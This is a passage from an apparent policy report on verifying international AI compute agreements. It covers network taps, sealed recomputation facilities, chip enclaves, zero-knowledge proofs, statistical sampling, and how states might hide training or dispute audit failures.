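In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was, based on factors such as how much access inspectors had and whether a host could refuse them. START scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, although it covers weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues found that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. They expect AI agreements to rely mostly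 on reporting, with little access to models or training data.

The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure a treaty's provisions rather than whether the parties carry them out. New START has the second-highest score, but its inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the American-Soviet treaties to both sides having similar reasons to demand strict checks and a similar ability to carry them out. The United States and China are less evenly matched in chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work included in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China could raise the same objection to a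 treaty that froze each side's chips at current numbers, even if inspectors could count them well.

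## How could a data centre show what it ran without exposing its models?

Inspectors would need a record the host could not alter to learn what a country's AI chips had computed, because counting the chips would not show this. They would also need a way to check the record without seeing the models, code or user data behind it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one of the most detailed designs. It assumes that the two sides are rival states, each helped by its own companies, and that neither trusts a processor it did not make itself.

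In this design, equipment at the data centre records everything that goes in and out, in a form inspectors cannot read. The inspectors later pick a few records at random, and a sealed facility checks only those.

### Recording one request

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels over optical fibre to a group of servers, which compute an answer and send it back the same way. The host is not allowed to connect these servers to the outside world any other way. A network tap on the fibre copies passing traffic without interrupting it. Taps are an established technology. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp its network traffic.

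The tap cannot distinguish a question from a software update. It gathers the passing data into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and hashes each group. As with warhead records, the hash commits the host to the data without revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies this equipment and gives an example in which each hash covers 150 packets. If one answer fills 120 packets and the next fills 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second.

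The inspectors receive only the hashes. The host keeps the data and a log of which hashes belong to which answers. The groups of packets have to be fairly large, or inspectors could guess their contents and test the guesses against the hashes, as they could with short warhead records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that groups of 100 packets would prevent this.

The host has to keep the data for as long as the agreement requires. A company that normally deletes its users' conversations after a month might have to store them for years. The system would hide those conversations from inspectors, but a data breach at the company would expose more of them.

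### Why each side can use its own processors

Inspectors have to trust the tap, so it would contain their own processors. A rival's processors would then be reading the host's secrets, so the host would want to be sure they sent out only hashes.

The solution is a passive optical splitter. The simplest kind consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no chip or software, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The two sides would use splitters as follows:

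1. The inspectors' tap sends its hashes through a splitter, which gives the host an identical copy.
2. The host hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results. Any difference means that the tap has made a mistake or sent something else.
3. The host relays the hashes to the inspectors through its own equipment, so the tap never communicates with them directly.
4. Another splitter returns a copy of the relayed hashes to the tap, which checks that the host has not changed them.

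Designers of warhead instruments struggled to decide which side should handle the equipment last. Here the host handles the hashes last, but the inspectors' tap can immediately detect if the host alters one. This works because any two processors that hash the same data correctly produce identical results.

A data centre with splitters still needs physical security, because inspectors must make sure that no cable bypasses the tap. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras or guards continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Either side could also take randomly chosen splitters to a laboratory.

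### Checking a record in a sealed facility

Days or years later, the inspectors choose a hash at random. The host must then send the data behind it into a sealed facility inside the data centre, perhaps as small as three racks of servers. The facility holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each set receives the same data and carries out the same steps:

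1. It hashes the data and confirms that the result matches the hash the inspectors chose.
2. It runs the declared model again on the user's question.
3. It compares the new answer with the recorded one.
4. It checks the work against the agreement, for example by confirming that the model is on a list of approved models.

If the computers agree, the facility releases a verdict in a format the two sides chose in advance. For a compliant record, the verdict might be just the hash.

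Running a large model requires fast AI chips, which may be too complex for either side to trust. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device therefore gives the fast chip the question but not the recorded answer, then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one. A tampered chip could not simply return the recorded answer, because it would not have access to it.

Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a host that cheats could be caught later by checks that did not exist at the time.

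In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A single shared site would be easier to protect than a sealed facility in every data centre, but the host's secrets would have to leave its buildings. A host that refused to let even encrypted model weights leave would have to accept a sealed facility in each of its data centres.

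### What 3,200 checks can find

Cankaya and colleagues point out that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200). As with warheads, this chance hardly depends on the total number of records, even for a company that answers 17 billion requests a day.

Even a false share of 0.1 percent could matter. Across 200,000 chips, it equals the work of 200, and about 230 chips could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed training limit of 10^24 operations in 100 days. But inspectors would repeat the audit daily, and after 100 days they would have made 320,000 checks, enough for a 96 percent chance of detecting a false share of 0.001 percent, or the work of two chips. If inspectors recognised only half of the false records they examined, they would need twice as many checks for the same chance of detection.

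Cankaya argues that these odds favour the inspectors because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid detection every time. It will be deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the harm it would then suffer, is greater than what it expects to gain from cheating.

However, the formula applies only to work that leaves a record. Taps at the edge of the building capture only what enters and leaves, so a host could train a forbidden model inside and the taps would record nothing unusual until the model or its answers left. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit because their gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out. To detect the training itself, inspectors would need taps between the servers or some other evidence.

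Inspectors could also test the computers' memory by filling it with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces back within a very short time. A machine that was also storing a secret model would not have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that clearing a group of servers in this way would take tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their disks. By the time the draft appeared, the engineering firm Amodo Design had run early experiments on wiping memory.

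### What the taps would cost

The percentages below are the proposers' own estimates. Those for the taps come from Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, and the storage estimate comes from Cankaya and colleagues.

| Equipment | Share of the data centre's cost | For a $10 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the building's edge | Under 0.01% | Under $1 million |
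| Optical taps between servers | About 0.2–1.5% | $20–150 million |
| A year's storage for the host | Under 1% | Under $100 million |

Taps at the edge of the data centre are cheap because a chatbot's answers take up much less space than the data its servers exchange while computing them. Taps inside the building would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording it all.

Some of the internal connections are copper, and a piece of glass cannot split the electrical signals they carry. Tapping them would require manufacturers of switches or signal boosters to modify their products, which Cankaya expects to take at least a year before production could start. In optical links, splitting the beam weakens it, and engineers still have to establish whether the fastest links would work with the remaining light.

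The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, with every token sent separately in 200 bytes. Storing the resulting 1,260 petabytes a year would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Sending several tokens together and compressing the data could reduce the volume by a large factor.

The estimate for taps at the edge could be too low. It assumes total traffic is at most about 100 times what the chatbot's users generate, and Cankaya lists the real composition of data-centre traffic as an open question. The table also leaves out the guards, the inspections and the sealed facility.

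Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. At the time of their paper, they had not yet tested the design on real hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, some 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built the main components separately, and some of those components run at full speed. This is good evidence that the device can be built, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

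### Could the AI chips produce the evidence?

Inspectors would need much less equipment if they could trust the AI chips. Some leading chips already have a secure enclave, a protected mode in which the chip runs an agreed program on data that nobody outside can read. The chip then produces an attestation, a digitally signed statement of which program it ran. A host could load its model, inspectors could load secret test questions, and both would learn only the score.

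*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted such features with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined. The pilot suggests that enclaves are practical between partners who cooperate. Harack and colleagues think that states could introduce them quickly, since the hardware is already on sale.

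Enclaves are much less convincing between rivals. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of security technology from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Inspectors would also have to believe that the chip's manufacturer had not secretly helped its own government.

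States could instead ask for new AI chips designed for verification. Such chips might log all their work, or block anything the agreement forbids. Harack and colleagues expect new chips to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. Inspectors would have the same difficulty checking these chips as they have checking those in warhead instruments. A host would also worry that a rival might use the blocking mechanism to shut down its data centres. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

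A quicker option is to attach a separate security processor to each existing AI chip. The leading proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, which inspectors' software would compare with the declared work, and could control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Baker and colleagues record $4.1 million in grants for this research in 2024, which is not much for hardware that must resist a hostile state.

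### Replacing the sealed facility with a proof

Zero-knowledge proofs, which the Warhead Passport uses to check records, could also show that a particular model produced a particular answer. The host would produce the proof on its own computers, so the two sides would not need the sealed facility. They would still need the taps, because a proof about one request can't show whether the host ran other work it did not declare.

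The main obstacle is the amount of computing the proofs require. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Proving every request would be impractical, but proving a sample might be feasible. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips working only on proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had been misreported.

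If zkLLM's computing overhead continued to grow with the square root of model size, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, or 0.5 percent of the fleet. Cankaya cites no test of this on a model of that size.

Another problem is that the proofs work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the result may differ slightly from what the chip produced. Most of these systems also reveal a model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which companies may consider secret, although they hide its weights. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for an older kind of network used mainly for images. Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a fallback until they improve.

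### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Each could in principle check an entire agreement by itself, so a host would have to evade all six.

| Layer | What states would have to build | How soon it might be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that resist tampering, with designs both sides can check | Existing features are available now but may be insecure; new ones would take several years, according to Harack and colleagues |
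| Network taps | Taps, software to analyse the traffic, and a trusted facility | Perhaps several months for the devices, according to Harack and colleagues; longer for the whole system |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and models of the power each task should use | Probably years, since Scher and Thiergart say this of most technical methods |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential channels, protection and rewards | Soon, with limited preparation |
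| Interviews with staff | Access to staff and an agreed list of questions | Soon, with limited preparation |
| National intelligence | Little that is new | Already in use |

Power meters can expose secret work because it uses electricity. Secret work also slows down everything else on the same chips. If a data centre draws more power than its declared work should need, or takes longer to finish, inspectors would ask why. The method is imprecise, and in a data centre with 200,000 chips, an error of 1 percent could hide the work of 2,000.

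Inspectors could start visiting data centres at once to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states accept more such visits while the technical methods are unfinished. But inspectors cannot tell what servers are computing by looking at them. They could find out by examining the code and weights, but they would also learn the host's secrets.

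Staff already know those secrets and could report a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one did. But a careful host would tell far fewer people. With 20 trusted staff, the chance falls to 18 percent, and it may fall further as AI does more of the work of building AI.

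Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They estimate that the off-chip devices would take several months, but states would also have to build a secure facility, hire skilled attackers to test everything, and install the equipment in many data centres. The five-year figure is more useful for planning a treaty because it covers the whole system. Even five years may be too short, since about thirty years of research on warhead instruments failed to produce an information barrier that satisfied both sides.

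### Getting the same answer twice

The sealed facility is useful only if rerunning an honest host's work gives the same result. AI chips round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 plus 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers together first and then added them to 100, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. In a language model, such a difference can occasionally change one word, and every later word depends on that one.

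Inspectors could accept answers that are nearly the same, but they would then have to decide how much difference to allow. Allowing any difference would also leave the host some room for hidden communication, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the biggest remaining weakness of their design.

Cankaya proposes instead that the host record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the host divided the work among its chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. The facility could then imitate the original order of calculations on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, an openly available model with about 4 billion weights, using software not yet designed for speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has also released software that makes a large commercial model's results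 repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Imitating one chip on another is slow. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes around 10,000 times as much computation, and thought the method practical only on a very small scale. Checking a random sample of requests might keep the scale small enough. Rechecking 3,200 requests would then take as much computation as answering 32 million, about 0.2 percent of a day's work for a company that handles 17 billion a day. But a request that originally took ten seconds would take more than a day to check unless many processors shared the job.

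### Training spread over many sites

A host might divide a forbidden training run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each, and think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small ones. Harack and colleagues plan for the same possibility, assuming that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues limit their system to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not cover the 230-chip run that could reach 10^24 operations.

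Limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips would make it harder to train a model across them. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, the group would produce roughly one megabyte of plain text per second. An outside connection limited to that rate would still let the group answer users' questions, but exchanging a terabyte of updates with other groups after each round of training would take more than 11 days.

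This method needs no access to the host's code, and engineers could implement it with minor changes to existing technology. It would weaken as developers learned to train with fewer or smaller exchanges. It would also hinder permitted training, so a host would probably accept it only for data centres it had declared for running finished models.

### Fault or violation?

A check in the sealed facility can fail in several ways. If the host cannproduce the data behind a hash, or the data do not match it, the host has failed the check outright. If the data match but the recomputed answer differs, the host may have lied about the work, or a chip or program may have malfunctioned. If the facility's own computers disagree, the facility releases no verdict, and the two sides must find out why.

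Faults are common in large data centres. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 a day. Most would probably not affect the records that inspectors check. But if only one honest record in 10,000 failed for technical reasons, an audit of 3,200 records would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one failure. With daily audits, the host would face a false alarm about twice a week.

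The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every failure as cheating, but a host could cheat and blame the equipment if they always accepted technical excuses. Before states rely on the systems, Cankaya wants engineers to measure how often they fail when the host is honest. Cankaya also wants the two sides to agree on how much more the host must disclose at each stage of an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more access or a temporary shutdown. Inspectors would also have to establish whether the data centre's operator or one of its customers was responsible.

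AI inspectors could repeat a failed check, unlike the teams who practised dismantling a warhead in Jülich. As long as the host keeps the data, the facility can rerun the check on different computers. The rerun should pass if a random fault caused the first failure, but it will fail again if the record is false.

### Was the work allowed?

Even a perfect recomputation shows only that the host reported its work truthfully. Inspectors must still decide whether the agreement permitted that work. This is easy if the rule is a list of approved models, because the computers can compare hashes. It is much harder if the rule forbids certain uses, such as large-scale fraud or help with biological weapons, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question about a virus.

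The facility would have to make thousands of such judgements. Human reviewers would see private conversations and remember them, whereas an AI reviewer's memory can be wiped. Cankaya describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used power consumption and similar data to tell training from ordinary use. Agentic Witnessing proposes a model that reads private files and may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Neither shows how well such a reviewer would cope with a host that wrote its records to mislead it.

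Sampling is also poorly suited to finding rare but dangerous uses. If one request in a million broke the rules, a company answering 17 billion requests a day would answer 17,000 forbidden ones, but 3,200 random checks would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including any of them. To find such requests, the host would have to screen all its traffic, and inspectors would have to verify that it ran the screening program on every request.

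Rules about what a model can do depend on immature tests. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even if engineers solve the security problems. Baker and colleagues point out that showing a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing does not prove it is safe. An agreement could therefore permit the systems it was meant to prevent, even if the records were accurate and the hosts honest.
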